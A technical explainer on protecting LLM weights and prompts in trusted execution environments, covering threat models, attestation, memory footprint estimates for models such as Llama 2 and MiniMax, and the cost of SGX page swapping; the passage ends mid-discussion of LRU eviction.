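# Protected memory and page swapping when large language models run in trusted execution environments

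## Enclaves, protected memory and how a language model uses memory

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Someone who rents a computer can run a program in a TEE to keep the program's data from the computer's owner. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which the computer reads repeatedly while it produces an answer. A TEE's protected memory may be too small to hold the weights.

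When a language model runs in a rented data centre, whoever controls the machine may be able to steal the owner's model weights or the user's prompts. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere. Prompts may contain a medical history or a draft contract. In one of the paper's examples, someone steals health records that an insurer's model was processing and trains another model on them. Strangers then use ordinary queries to extract names and addresses from the second model. The owner and user may not trust each other either. For example, a hospital may send its prompts to one company's model on another company's machines.

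Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data before computing with it. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data, but Chrapek and colleagues judge it far too slow for language models. Watermarks in a model help its owner prove theft afterwards but don't protect the prompt. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that TEEs are the only practical protection at present. Intel, which sells TEEs, supported their work, but the speed gap they report is wide enough that their conclusion probably doesn't depend on that support.

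### What a TEE guarantees, and against whom

A security guarantee holds against a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can do. Here the attacker is the host, meaning the operating system or hypervisor outside the TEE and whoever controls it. A hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) sets out a threat model for one of Intel's TEEs in which the host may control the firmware that starts the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices. The host may also interrupt the protected program at any moment, try to read or write any address, and feed the program false inputs. This threat model makes sense even if the cloud company is not malicious. Reshetova and Bilbao point out in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that host software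 is large and offers many openings for attack, so a user gains by not having to rely on it.

A TEE offers confidentiality and integrity against such a host, which can neither read the protected data nor change it unnoticed. *DR.SGX* (2017) reports that in Intel's older technology, data is unencrypted only inside the processor, in its registers and caches, and the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. The processor also blocks the host's attempts to read protected memory through the normal route.

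The guarantee has gaps, and some of them matter a good deal later on.

- **Availability.** The host can always starve or stop the program. Reshetova and Bilbao list processor time, memory and network bandwidth among the things it may withhold.
- **Physical replay.** Older Intel processors kept a tree of hashes over protected memory, which exposed any attempt to put back an old copy of the data. This guarantee, that data read back is the latest version, is called freshness. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, the tree does not scale to large memories, and Intel's processors from the Ice Lake generation onwards do without it. An attacker with equipment on the memory bus could therefore replay old contents, though not read them.
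- **Side channels.** An attacker can learn from how a program behaves without reading its data. In a presentation on AMD's SEV-SNP, Singh names "page fault side channels" among the attacks that the technology does not stop. Cheng and colleagues likewise place timing and power analysis outside the threat model of Intel's TDX. Reshetova and Bilbao count side channels as part of the surface open to attack. In practice much of the defence falls to whoever writes the software inside.

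### Attestation and sealing

A remote user cannot see whether her prompt goes to a real TEE or to a program that imitates one. Attestation settles this with signed evidence from the hardware of which code is running. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, give the steps for an enclave, the kind of TEE that shields a single application:

1. The host copies the enclave's initial code and data into protected memory. The processor computes a hash of the contents as they arrive, and the final hash, *M*, is the enclave's measurement.
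2. The user sends the enclave a number *g^A*, where *A* is her secret. The enclave picks its own secret *B* and returns *g^B*, along with a signature over *g^A*, *g^B* and *M*.
3. The user checks the signature against a certificate from the processor's manufacturer and compares *M* with the value she expects. If either check fails, she sends nothing further.
4. Both sides compute the same key, *g^(AB)*, which an eavesdropper cannot derive from the messages. The user encrypts her secrets with it and sends them in.

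The host carries out the first step, so it can read everything in the initial image. A model owner who wants to hide the weights must therefore leave them out of that image or include them only in encrypted form, and release the key after attestation succeeds.

On Intel machines, Intel's Quoting Enclave produces the signature. Cheng and colleagues explain that Intel's technology for whole virtual machines also relies on this enclave. That technology keeps a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state, and *SoK* (2025) describes four further registers for software that loads later. A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. A program that copies every prompt to an outside log can still attest correctly, so someone needs to have inspected the code. The user still depends on Intel for the hardware and the certificates.

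Sealing saves the owner from repeating attestation and sending the whole model again after every restart. The enclave encrypts data with a key that only a particular enclave on a particular machine can recover, and stores the result on the host's disk. The key comes from a secret that differs between processors, according to *S3ML* (2020), a design for serving machine-learning models from enclaves. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) describes two ways a developer can bind the key. A key bound to the measurement works only for exactly the same code, so after a software update the new version cannot open the old files. A key bound to the developer's identity still works after an update, but it lets every enclave from that developer on that machine open the files. Neither choice provides freshness by itself, because the host controls the disk and can return an old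 sealed file in place of the latest one.

### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and the secure world

The main designs differ in how much software they put inside the protected area. Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, protects an enclave, which holds part or all of one application. Dhanraj, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves*, describe an enclave as a protected range of addresses inside an ordinary process. Its contents occupy the enclave page cache (EPC), a region of memory that all enclaves on the machine share and that early processors limited to 128 MB. Code outside the enclave cannot read it, but code inside can read ordinary memory, and several methods in later sections use this to fetch encrypted weights.

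SGX originally required programmers to split an application by hand into a trusted and an untrusted part. Chrapek and colleagues instead used Gramine, a small library that provides the operating system functions an application needs, so the application can run in an enclave with few changes. Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop processors but kept it in its server processors.

Confidential virtual machine technology protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Each protected machine has its own encryption key. Under TDX, Intel-signed software called the TDX Module takes over the parts of the hypervisor's work that could expose secrets. Under SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the chip manages the keys. SEV-SNP also maintains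 a table that ties each physical page of memory to one address in a guest (Linux kernel documentation, *AMD Memory Encryption*), so the hypervisor cannot substitute one page for another unnoticed.

This route is much easier for language models because standard Linux and standard machine-learning software run inside the virtual machine. But the user has to trust more components, which under TDX include the guest's entire operating system and its services, whereas an enclave with Gramine needs only the small library.

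Arm's TrustZone, an older design familiar from phones, divides a processor's software into a normal world and a secure world, and software in the normal world cannot read the secure world's data. This suits a phone maker that wants to isolate a few trusted programs better than it suits a cloud with many customers who don't trust one another. Arm later designed its Confidential Compute Architecture for such clouds, adding a "Realm World" that isolates confidential virtual machines from the host and from one another.

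### Pages, and who manages them

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses by consulting page tables that the operating system maintains. Translation works in blocks called pages. On a 64-bit Intel processor, the lowest 12 bits of an address stay unchanged, so a page usually holds 2^12 = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB. Costan and Devadas describe how the processor uses the next 36 bits, in four groups of nine, to find the page's physical location through four levels of tables. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte weights fills 8,192 pages, and a language model has many such matrices.

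Every entry in a page table has a flag that shows whether the page is present. If a program accesses a page whose flag is zero, the processor triggers a page fault, which interrupts the program and calls the operating system. The operating system can then supply the page and let the program resume. Page swapping, or paging, uses this mechanism to run programs larger than the computer's memory. The operating system moves pages that seem idle to somewhere slower and brings them back when a program needs them. To choose which pages to move, it can check two more flags, which the processor sets when a program reads from or writes to a page.

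Intel left this arrangement in place for SGX so that existing operating systems would keep working. The host still assigns EPC pages to enclaves, writes the page tables and picks which pages to move out when the EPC is full, but the processor now checks its work. *The Heisenberg Defense* (2017) describes how the hardware keeps its own record of every EPC page and compares the host's mapping with it, so that the host cannot substitute a wrong page or remove write protection. When a fault occurs inside an enclave, the processor saves the program's register values in protected memory and replaces them with dummy values before giving the host control.

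The host manages memory that it cannot read, which causes both of the difficulties in this subject. First, swapping requires extra work, because a page must be encrypted before it leaves protected memory, and the processor must decrypt and check it when it returns. Second, swapping leaks information. Each request identifies the missing page so that the host can supply it, and a series of requests can reveal which parts of its memory the program is using. The sequence of addresses or pages that a program touches is called its access pattern, and encrypting the contents of memory does not hide it.

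Confidential virtual machines reduce the host's role in managing memory but do not eliminate it. The guest's operating system manages its applications' memory, as Dhanraj and colleagues note, and can rearrange it without involving the host. Under TDX the TDX Module, not the hypervisor, controls the translation of private addresses. But the hypervisor still chooses which physical pages the guest receives, and the guest must accept each one before using it.

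### Inference as a memory workload

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplying these vectors by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. During inference, three kinds of data occupy memory.

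The weights stay fixed during inference, and all users of a model can share one copy. Activations are the intermediate vectors passed through the model's layers, and the program can overwrite most of them once the next layer has used them. The KV cache is used in attention, the step where a token draws on the tokens before it. For a token with vector *x*, a layer computes a query *xW_Q*, a key *xW_K* and a value *xW_V*, where the three *W*s are matrices of weights. It compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens and adds up their values in proportion to how well the keys match. Earlier keys and values do not change when the text grows, so the program stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them. The cache gains an entry in every layer for every token, and each conversation needs its own cache. Keeping the weights secret matters to the model's owner, while keeping the activations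 and KV cache secret matters mainly to the user, because they derive from the prompt.

Inference has two phases with very different demands on memory. In prefill, the program processes the whole prompt in parallel. It stacks the vectors of *n* tokens into a matrix *X* with *n* rows and computes *XW*, so each weight fetched from memory is used for *n* tokens. In decoding, the program produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. *X* then has a single row, so the processor does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches, and fetching the weights tends to take longer than the arithmetic.

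A dense model applies all its layers in full to every token. When it decodes for a single user (batch size one), the program reads nearly all the weights for each output token, from the first layer to the last, and then starts again at the first. The exception is the table that turns tokens into vectors, from which the program needs only the current token's row. Which row it reads depends on the text, and this matters when the host can observe memory accesses. Mixture-of-experts models skip many more weights because they select only a few blocks for each token.

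When a program serves several users at once, it can take one token from each conversation through a layer together. It then reads the layer's weights once for the whole batch, so less data moves per token. Chrapek and colleagues saw this benefit in their measurements. They also found that memory becomes the bottleneck again as the input grows, because the program must read a larger KV cache for each new token.

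Swapping works well for programs that keep returning to a small part of their memory and leave the rest idle. A dense model uses nearly all of its weights to decode each token, so for every token the system has to reload any weights that do not fit in protected memory.

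## Working out how much protected memory a model needs

How much a system has to swap depends on the gap between the memory a model needs and the memory the hardware protects. Anyone can estimate the need in advance from a few numbers in the model's published configuration:

*protected memory* = weights + KV cache + activations + runtime and buffers

*weights* = parameters × bytes per parameter

*KV cache* = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens × batch size

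A parameter is a single weight, which commonly takes 16 bits, or two bytes. In the KV cache line, the factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Each layer performs attention several times in parallel. Each parallel unit, called a head, has its own queries, and the head dimension is the number of entries in one head's key or value. *vToken* (2026), a paper on managing the cache, gives the formula for models in which every head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. For these models, the formula uses the number of distinct sets, called KV heads, rather than the total number of heads.

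A gigabyte (GB) is 10^9 bytes and a gibibyte (GiB) is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more. Similarly, a megabyte (MB) is 10^6 bytes and a mebibyte (MiB) is 2^20 bytes.

### Llama 2 7B, term by term

Chrapek and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 2 7B, a dense model from Meta with nominally 7 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists its dimensions as 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a feed-forward size of 11,008. The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens.

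Each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. Together they hold 202.4 million parameters, so 32 layers hold 6.48 billion. The table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns the last vector into a choice of token add 131 million each. The total is 6.74 billion parameters, which take about 13.5 GB at 16 bits, 6.7 GB at 8 bits and 3.4 GB at 4 bits.

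A copy of the model's configuration on Hugging Face lists 32 KV heads, and dividing the hidden size of 4,096 by 32 heads gives a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit values, each token adds 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 512 KiB, to the cache. A conversation that reaches the model's limit of 4,096 tokens takes 2 GiB. Seven such conversations at once take 14 GiB, which is more than the weights take.

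Activations take little memory during decoding, because the program handles one token's vectors at a time and the longest in a layer takes 21.5 KiB. During prefill they grow with the prompt. For 4,096 tokens, the input to a layer takes 32 MiB, and two intermediate results in the feed-forward part take 86 MiB each. Attention can need much more. A program that stores the comparison of every token with every other, for all 32 heads at 16 bits, needs 1 GiB for that table. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt length (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*), so a prompt twice as long would need 4 GiB. Software can avoid most of this by working through the table in small tiles and never storing all of it. All 32 layers can reuse the same space, so these figures don't have to be multiplied by 32.

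The last term covers the program's code and libraries, the buffers through which data enters and leaves, and, in a confidential virtual machine, the guest's operating system. No simple formula gives its size, so it is safest to measure it. Memory use can peak during loading. If a program copies an entire encrypted model into protected memory and decrypts it into a second area there, it briefly needs room for two copies of the weights.

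### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model but a smaller cache per token. The configuration file for a model derived from it, Hugging Face's *Platypus2-70B / config.json*, lists 80 layers and 64 attention heads but only 8 KV heads. With a head dimension of 128, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. If all 64 heads had their own keys and values, it would take 2.5 MiB. The 70B model's 69 billion parameters take 138 GB at 16 bits, including 1.7 GB for each layer.

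In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer chooses among small feed-forward blocks called experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an openly published example with 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for any one token. Each of its 62 layers has 256 experts and uses eight at a time. The memory budget has to cover all the parameters, not only the active ones, because the router chooses again in every layer for every token and the program cannot predict which experts it will need. At 8 bits, the precision in the model's configuration on Hugging Face, the full model takes about 230 GB, compared with 9.8 GB for the active parameters. The experts account for about 98% of the total, calculated from the same configuration.

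Since only a small share of the model is active at a time, a system could keep only some experts in protected memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a system for running language models in TrustZone on phones, instead loads every expert. The paper lists this as a limitation because the model may not use all of them for a given answer.

MiniMax has since released a larger model. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, which draws on MiniMax's model card and configuration, gives it 427 billion parameters, 60 layers, 4 KV heads and a context of about a million tokens. The table compares these models with the 8-billion-parameter version of *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small dense models. All figures are calculated for a 16-bit cache and one conversation, and those for the weights exclude scaling factors.

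| Model | Weights at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Cache per token | Cache at 4,096 tokens | Cache at the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5 / 6.7 / 3.4 GB | 512 KiB | 2 GiB | 2 GiB (4,096 tokens) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 16 / 8 / 4 GB | 136 KiB | 0.5 GiB | 34 GiB (256K tokens) |
| Llama 2 70B | 138 / 69 / 34 GB | 320 KiB | 1.25 GiB | 1.25 GiB (4,096 tokens) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 460 / 230 / 115 GB | 248 KiB | 1 GiB | 46.5 GiB (192K tokens) |
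| MiniMax-M3 | 854 / 427 / 214 GB | 120 KiB | 0.5 GiB | 120 GiB (1M tokens) |

Newer designs have cut the cache per token, but the maximum context length has grown by a much larger factor. Ministral 3 8B needs about a quarter of Llama 2 7B's cache for a conversation of the same length. At its maximum context length, its cache takes 34 GiB, over twice the size of its 16-bit weights.

The formula assumes that every layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, but not all models do this. Tan and colleagues survey designs that store compressed entries, and others that combine the earlier text into a state that stays the same size as the conversation grows. With sparse attention, which MiniMax-M3 uses, each query reads only some of the stored entries. This saves computation and memory traffic, but the entries still take up memory. For a model that mixes designs, one has to calculate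 the memory for each layer separately and add up the results.

Such savings can reduce accuracy. MiniMax's engineers tried sliding-window attention for M2, in which some layers attend only to recent tokens and could discard older entries. On one retrieval test, the change left the score at 99 with 32K tokens of text but lowered it from 90 to 72 with 128K tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that the engineers kept full attention in every layer, so the plain formula applies to M2.

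### Estimates against measured footprints

The weights term is reliable. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose weights take up about 65% of a GPU's 40 GB of memory. That is about 26 GB, or two bytes per parameter. Activations take up only a small fraction of the remaining memory.

The cache term can be far too low because serving software may reserve more memory than it fills. In the systems examined in the same paper, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory reserved for the cache held tokens, so anyone planning for such software would have to multiply the cache term by 2.6 to 4.9. The paper's remedy, PagedAttention, allocates the cache in small blocks as a conversation grows. (Despite the name, these blocks are not the processor's pages.) *vToken* gives 16 tokens as the typical block size, which is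 8 MiB for Llama 2 7B, so each conversation wastes less than 8 MiB. Many serving programs now allocate the cache this way, but a small inference program written for an enclave may not.

Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B at 8 bits with a 512-token prompt on a phone-class board. The parameters took about 8 GB of the 8.4 GB total, so the cache, activations and everything else added only 5%. Their inference program is small, and it served one user with a short prompt.

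The figures from servers are a looser guide to the minimum. Chrapek and colleagues found 128 GB sufficient for Llama 2 7B in all their cost comparisons, which used up to 128 prompts at once, with 128 input and 128 output tokens each. By the formula, the largest of these needs 16 GiB of cache and 12.6 GiB of weights, so 128 GB is probably well above the minimum.

Their result for Llama 2 70B is harder to reconcile with the formula. They report that the model did not fit into the memory attached to one of the server's two processors. The server had 512 GiB, or 256 GiB per processor if split evenly, while the 16-bit weights take 128.5 GiB. The software may have held a second copy of the weights while loading or rearranging them, which would bring the total to 257 GiB. Whatever the cause, adding up only the weights and cache would not have predicted this result.

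### What has to be inside at once

Reported protected memory requirements for language models range from tens of megabytes to many gigabytes, even for models of similar size. They differ mostly because designs vary in how much of the model they keep in protected memory at once. The figures below are all for Llama 2 7B at 16-bit precision.

A program that loads one matrix at a time needs 32 MiB of protected memory for a 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix and 86 MiB for a feed-forward matrix. A program that loads a whole layer at a time needs about 405 MB, or twice that if it fetches the next layer while computing the current one. Keeping the entire model in protected memory requires more than 13 GB.

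Designs that treat only a small addition to the model as secret need the least protected memory. A company may take a public model and fine-tune it with a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each one it adapts. At rank 16, the thin matrices measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 and together hold 131,072 parameters. Adapters on two matrices in each of the 32 layers take about 17 MB. That would fit into almost any enclave, but it protects only what the company added.

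These figures exclude the KV cache, which takes 64 MiB per layer for 4,096 tokens. A program that keeps one layer inside must also keep the full 2 GiB cache there, or encrypt each layer's share and move it in and out with the weights. Leaving the cache outside unencrypted exposes the user's text. It also matters to an owner who cares only about the weights, because Wang and colleagues count the cache and activations among the things that may help someone steal the model.

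### What the hardware offers

Llama 2 7B at 16 bits needs about 15.6 GB for its weights and one full-length conversation, not counting activations and the runtime. The next table compares this with published protected memory capacities.

| Technology | Capacity | Where the figure comes from | Does the model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Intel SGX | 128 MB, about 90 MB of it for the application | Hanzlik and colleagues | No, under 1% of it |
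| Intel SGX on current servers | Varies with the processor; ran models up to Llama 2 70B on servers with 512 GiB | Chrapek and colleagues | Yes |
| Intel TDX | Set for each virtual machine, within the server's memory (512 GiB in the tests) | Chrapek and colleagues | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 320 GiB in a rented confidential machine | Chrapek and colleagues | Yes |
| Arm TrustZone on phones | Usually fixed when the phone starts; at most 24 GB of memory in the whole phone | Wang and colleagues | Only by taking most of the phone's memory |
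| Nvidia H100 NVL, a confidential GPU | 94 GB | Chrapek and colleagues | Yes |

The early SGX figure of 90 MB comes from *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system that runs a model one layer at a time in an enclave on the user's own computer. One feed-forward matrix of Llama 2 7B at 16 bits is almost exactly that size, so it would leave no useful room for code or activations.

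Servers now support enough protected memory to hold a 7-billion-parameter model without difficulty. But the machine's owner may have configured less than the processor supports, which can cause paging. Chrapek and colleagues chose the largest enclave page cache available to avoid this. A model may also fit in the server's total memory but not in the memory attached to one processor. When Llama 2 70B was spread over both processors, the slowdown from SGX rose to as much as 230%.

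On phones, an 8-bit Llama-3-8B takes up 8.4 GB, at least 35% of the memory on any phone that Wang and colleagues consider. TrustZone can protect only contiguous stretches of physical memory, and systems usually reserve them when the device starts because finding a long free stretch later is slow. Ordinary apps then can't use the reserved memory, even when no one is using the model.

Chrapek and colleagues put the limit of one H100 GPU at about 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits, the weights take 60 GB and leave 34 GB for the cache and everything else. Lower precision raises the limit. At 8 bits, Llama 2 70B needs 69 GB for its weights, which would leave about 25 GB. MiniMax-M2 doesn't fit on a single card even at 4 bits.

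### What quantization, shorter contexts and smaller batches save

Quantization stores each weight as a small integer *q*, which takes fewer bits. The program divides the weights into groups and keeps a scale *s* for each group, often with an offset *z* called the zero point. It recovers each weight approximately as *s*(*q* − *z*). The scales and offsets also take space. For example, one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B on Hugging Face uses groups of 128 weights with zero points. If each scale takes 16 bits and each zero point takes 4, each weight takes 4 + 20/128, or about 4.16 bits.

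Real files usually exceed that, because makers leave some parts of a model at higher precision or use smaller groups. Nvidia's 4-bit version of the latest M2 model, listed on Hugging Face as *MiniMax-M2.7-NVFP4*, takes 140 GB on disk, or 4.9 bits per parameter. At half a byte per parameter it would take 115 GB. In *Confidential and Efficient Implementation of Lightweight Large Language Models*, Feng, Dong and Wang analysed the memory use of models up to 7 billion parameters to decide how much private memory a TDX virtual machine should get. They report that 4-bit weights took 70% less storage than 16-bit ones, which is 4.8 bits per parameter. Exactly 4 bits per parameter would have saved 75%. A budget of 0.6 bytes per parameter is therefore safer than 0.5 for a 4-bit model.

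Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache, which has its own precision. For Llama 2 7B with one conversation of 4,096 tokens, the cache makes up 14% of the combined size of the weights and cache when the weights are 16-bit, and 39% when they are 4-bit. With smaller weights, the number and length of conversations therefore have more effect on the total. The table starts with eight full-length conversations, and each later row adds one change to those before it.

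| Llama 2 7B | Weights | KV cache | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and cache, 8 conversations of 4,096 tokens | 13.5 GB | 17.2 GB | 30.7 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 6.7 GB | 17.2 GB | 23.9 GB |
| Conversations of 2,048 tokens | 6.7 GB | 8.6 GB | 15.3 GB |
| Cache at 8 bits | 6.7 GB | 4.3 GB | 11.0 GB |
| 2 conversations at a time | 6.7 GB | 1.1 GB | 7.8 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 3.4 GB | 1.1 GB | 4.4 GB |

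But smaller batches are less efficient. Chrapek and colleagues found that throughput with 16-bit weights kept rising until about 512 simultaneous conversations. At 256 tokens each, those conversations need 64 GiB of cache, five times the size of the weights. An operator who wants the lowest cost per token will therefore need far more protected memory than one who serves a single user.

Beam search pursues several candidate answers in parallel, so it increases the cache as a larger batch would. One test by Chrapek and colleagues used six prompts with four candidates each, and each candidate had 1,152 tokens of input and output. The cache would take 13.5 GiB if the candidates shared nothing, but candidates for the same prompt can share the prompt's part of it.

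None of these measures would make a model of this size fit in an early SGX enclave. Even at one bit per weight, Llama 2 7B would take 842 MB, more than nine times the 90 MB the application could use. At 4 bits per weight, 90 MB holds at most 180 million parameters, with no room left for a cache or the program itself.

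## What happens when the model does not fit: page swapping and its cost

When an enclave outgrows the EPC, the host swaps the enclave's pages in and out. This slows the program but doesn't change its output. Hanzlik and colleagues saw a marked slowdown once their enclave grew past 90 MB. By the calculation below, Llama 2 7B would take more than half a minute per token on such a machine.

### How SGX moves a page out and back

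Because the host may not read an enclave's pages, it has to evict them with special processor instructions, which fail if the host skips a step. One complication is that each processor core keeps recent address translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A core with an old translation could go on using a piece of protected memory after the host had given it to another enclave. Intel's *Enclave Operation*, a chapter of the company's developer manual, sets out the sequence that prevents this:

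1. The host removes the page from its page tables and runs the EBLOCK instruction on it. From now on, no core can create a new translation for the page.
2. The host runs ETRACK on the enclave, and the processor starts to record which cores may still hold old translations.
3. The host interrupts the cores that are running the enclave. Each core has to leave the enclave, which empties its TLB, and may return straight away.
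4. The host runs EWB. The processor encrypts the page, writes it to ordinary memory and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that nobody can forge without the key. It also stores a new version number for the page in protected memory.
5. Later, the program touches the missing page. The processor leaves the enclave and reports a page fault to the host.
6. The host finds a free page in the EPC and runs ELDU, supplying the encrypted page, its metadata and the location of its version number. The processor decrypts the page and checks the MAC. If the check succeeds, the page is back in protected memory and the processor erases the stored version number.
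7. The host restores the page table entry and resumes the enclave, which repeats the instruction that caused the fault.

The encryption in step 4 provides confidentiality. Integrity depends on the MAC and the first three steps. According to Intel's *EWB*, the write returns an error if the host has not blocked the page or if the tracking is incomplete. According to *Intel Software Guard Extensions (Intel SGX) Architecture for Oversubscription of Secure Memory* (Chakrabarti, Leslie-Hurd and colleagues, 2017), the page must return to the same enclave with the same type, permissions and virtual address, as well as the same contents. The host therefore can't exchange two genuine pages, for example to make a model use one layer's weights in place of another's.

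The version number provides freshness. Without it, the host could keep an old copy of a KV cache page and return it later with a valid MAC. This guarantee depends on the security of the protected memory that holds the number. On processors without a hash tree over protected memory, a physical attacker might be able to replay an old version number together with the old page, although software on the host cannot.

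The host can still return a page late or never, and the program has to wait without knowing whether the host is hostile or slow. The host also sees which page is missing, but not the last 12 bits of the requested address, which give the position within the page.

The version numbers also take up protected memory. According to Intel's *Enclave Access Control and Data Structures*, each evicted page needs an eight-byte version number, and one page holds 512 of them. Llama 2 7B at 16 bits fills about 3.3 million pages, so its version numbers would take 26 MB, more than a quarter of what an early SGX enclave could use. The host can evict pages of version numbers too, but it must then reload such a page before it can reload any page whose number is stored there.

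SGX also has to write model weights out at every eviction, which ordinary paging avoids. Because the program never changes the weights, an ordinary operating system with a copy on disk can drop a page of them from memory and read it again later. Under SGX, ELDU erases a page's version number when it loads the page back, so the copy outside can't be used again and the processor has to encrypt and write out the same weights the next time it evicts the page. If all of Llama 2 7B passes through the EPC for one token, 13.5 GB comes in and about as much goes out.

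### The cost of one fault

The time for a fault goes partly into leaving and resuming the enclave and partly into the paging instructions, which include the cryptography.

Two sources from 2017 report how long it takes to cross the enclave's boundary when no page moves. Weisse (2017) measured 8,600 to 17,000 processor cycles for calling a function inside an enclave, depending on what the caches held. An ordinary call to the operating system took 150. Orenbach (2017), in a conference talk, gave about 3,300 and 3,800 cycles for the two directions, or 7,100 for the round trip. At 3.5 GHz, the enclave call and the round trip take between 2 and 5 microseconds. A page fault leaves the enclave through an interruption rather than a call, so these figures are only a guide to how long it takes.

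The program also runs more slowly for a while after it returns. Orenbach put this indirect effect at a slowdown of 1.5 to 5 times. This must be partly because the core comes back with an empty TLB and has to look up address translations again.

*Autarky* (Orenbach, Baumann and Silberstein, 2020) proposes a change to SGX that would let an enclave handle its own page faults, and measures paging latency in a prototype. The prototype ran on a laptop with an Intel i7-1065G7, an Ice Lake processor with about 190 MB of usable EPC, and the results were averaged over 100,000 page fetches and evictions. Crossing the enclave boundary accounted for 40% to 50% of the latency, and the paging instructions and their cryptography accounted for most of the rest. Crossings probably take a smaller share of an ordinary SGX fault, because the prototype makes an extra call into the enclave's own fault handler that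 ordinary paging doesn't need.

In one of their application tests, a program decoded a 398 MB image, inverted its colours and encoded it again. Under ordinary SGX paging, it had 408,500 page faults and processed 38.7 MB per second. If the throughput refers to the decoded image, the run lasted 10.3 seconds, or roughly 25 microseconds per fault, including eviction and the program's own work on the image.

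The paper also estimates how fast the program would run without the crossings. The differences imply that leaving and resuming the enclave takes about 2.4 microseconds per fault, and the extra call to the handler takes about 3. If those 5.4 microseconds make up 40% to 50% of the latency, the total is between 11 and 13.5 microseconds. Without the extra call, it would be 8 to 10. Engineers who worked with the early processors, which had 128 MB of protected memory, assumed that a fault took 60,000 to 64,000 cycles, or 15 to 21 microseconds at 3 to 4 GHz.

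Ten microseconds is therefore a reasonable, if slightly optimistic, figure for calculations, but it applies to bare machines. When a hypervisor swaps the pages of enclaves inside its guests, it must intercept and emulate the guests' own paging instructions. Chakrabarti and colleagues at Intel found that this significantly increased paging overhead on a Xeon E3-1280 v5, and they proposed new instructions to avoid it.

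### From one fault to one token

The time to decode a token is roughly

*time per token* = missed pages × cost per fault + bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

The formula leaves out the time for arithmetic on the weights because this work usually overlaps with the slower memory reads during decoding. Llama 2 7B's 13.5 GB of weights fill about 3.3 million pages of 4,096 bytes each. If every page causes a fault, each microsecond spent handling a fault adds 3.3 seconds per token. At 10 microseconds per fault, the faults add 33 seconds per token, and at 20 microseconds they add 66.

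A processor that reads memory at 100 GB per second, a plausible speed for a server, would read the same weights in 0.13 seconds without page faults. Swapping at 10 microseconds per page delivers only 0.4 GB per second, which is about 250 times slower. A 200-token answer would take 27 seconds without swapping and nearly two hours with it.

Paging would still be too slow with faster crossings. Even if crossings made up half of the paging time and software removed them all, the paging instructions would still take over 16 seconds per token. Quantization reduces the total paging time in proportion to the bytes it saves. At 4 bits, the weights fill 0.82 million pages and the total falls to about 8 seconds per token.

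Extra processor cores may help somewhat, because several threads can fault at once. But the Linux driver for SGX holds a lock on the enclave while it writes out a page, so it writes out each enclave's pages one at a time. More threads also mean more cores to interrupt. The driver evicts pages in batches of 16 to limit the interruptions, but a full pass through the model still needs about 206,000 batches.

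Each pass through the weights takes 33 seconds, however many tokens the program handles in that pass. Prefill for a 500-token prompt therefore takes as long as generating one output token, if the activations stay in protected memory. Serving eight conversations together produces eight tokens per pass, but each conversation also has a KV cache, which fills 524,288 pages at 4,096 tokens. If these pages must also be swapped in, eight full-length conversations add 42 seconds, bringing the pass to 75 seconds, or about 9 seconds per output token.

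### Why a small shortfall slows the whole model

The number of these faults depends on which pages the host evicts, so a model that is 1% too large for protected memory does not necessarily suffer only 1% of them. A common policy is to evict the least recently used (LRU) page, on the assumption that a program will soon return to whatever it used last. But a dense language model reads its weights in the same order for every token, so the page it used longest ago, which LRU evicts, is the one it needs next.

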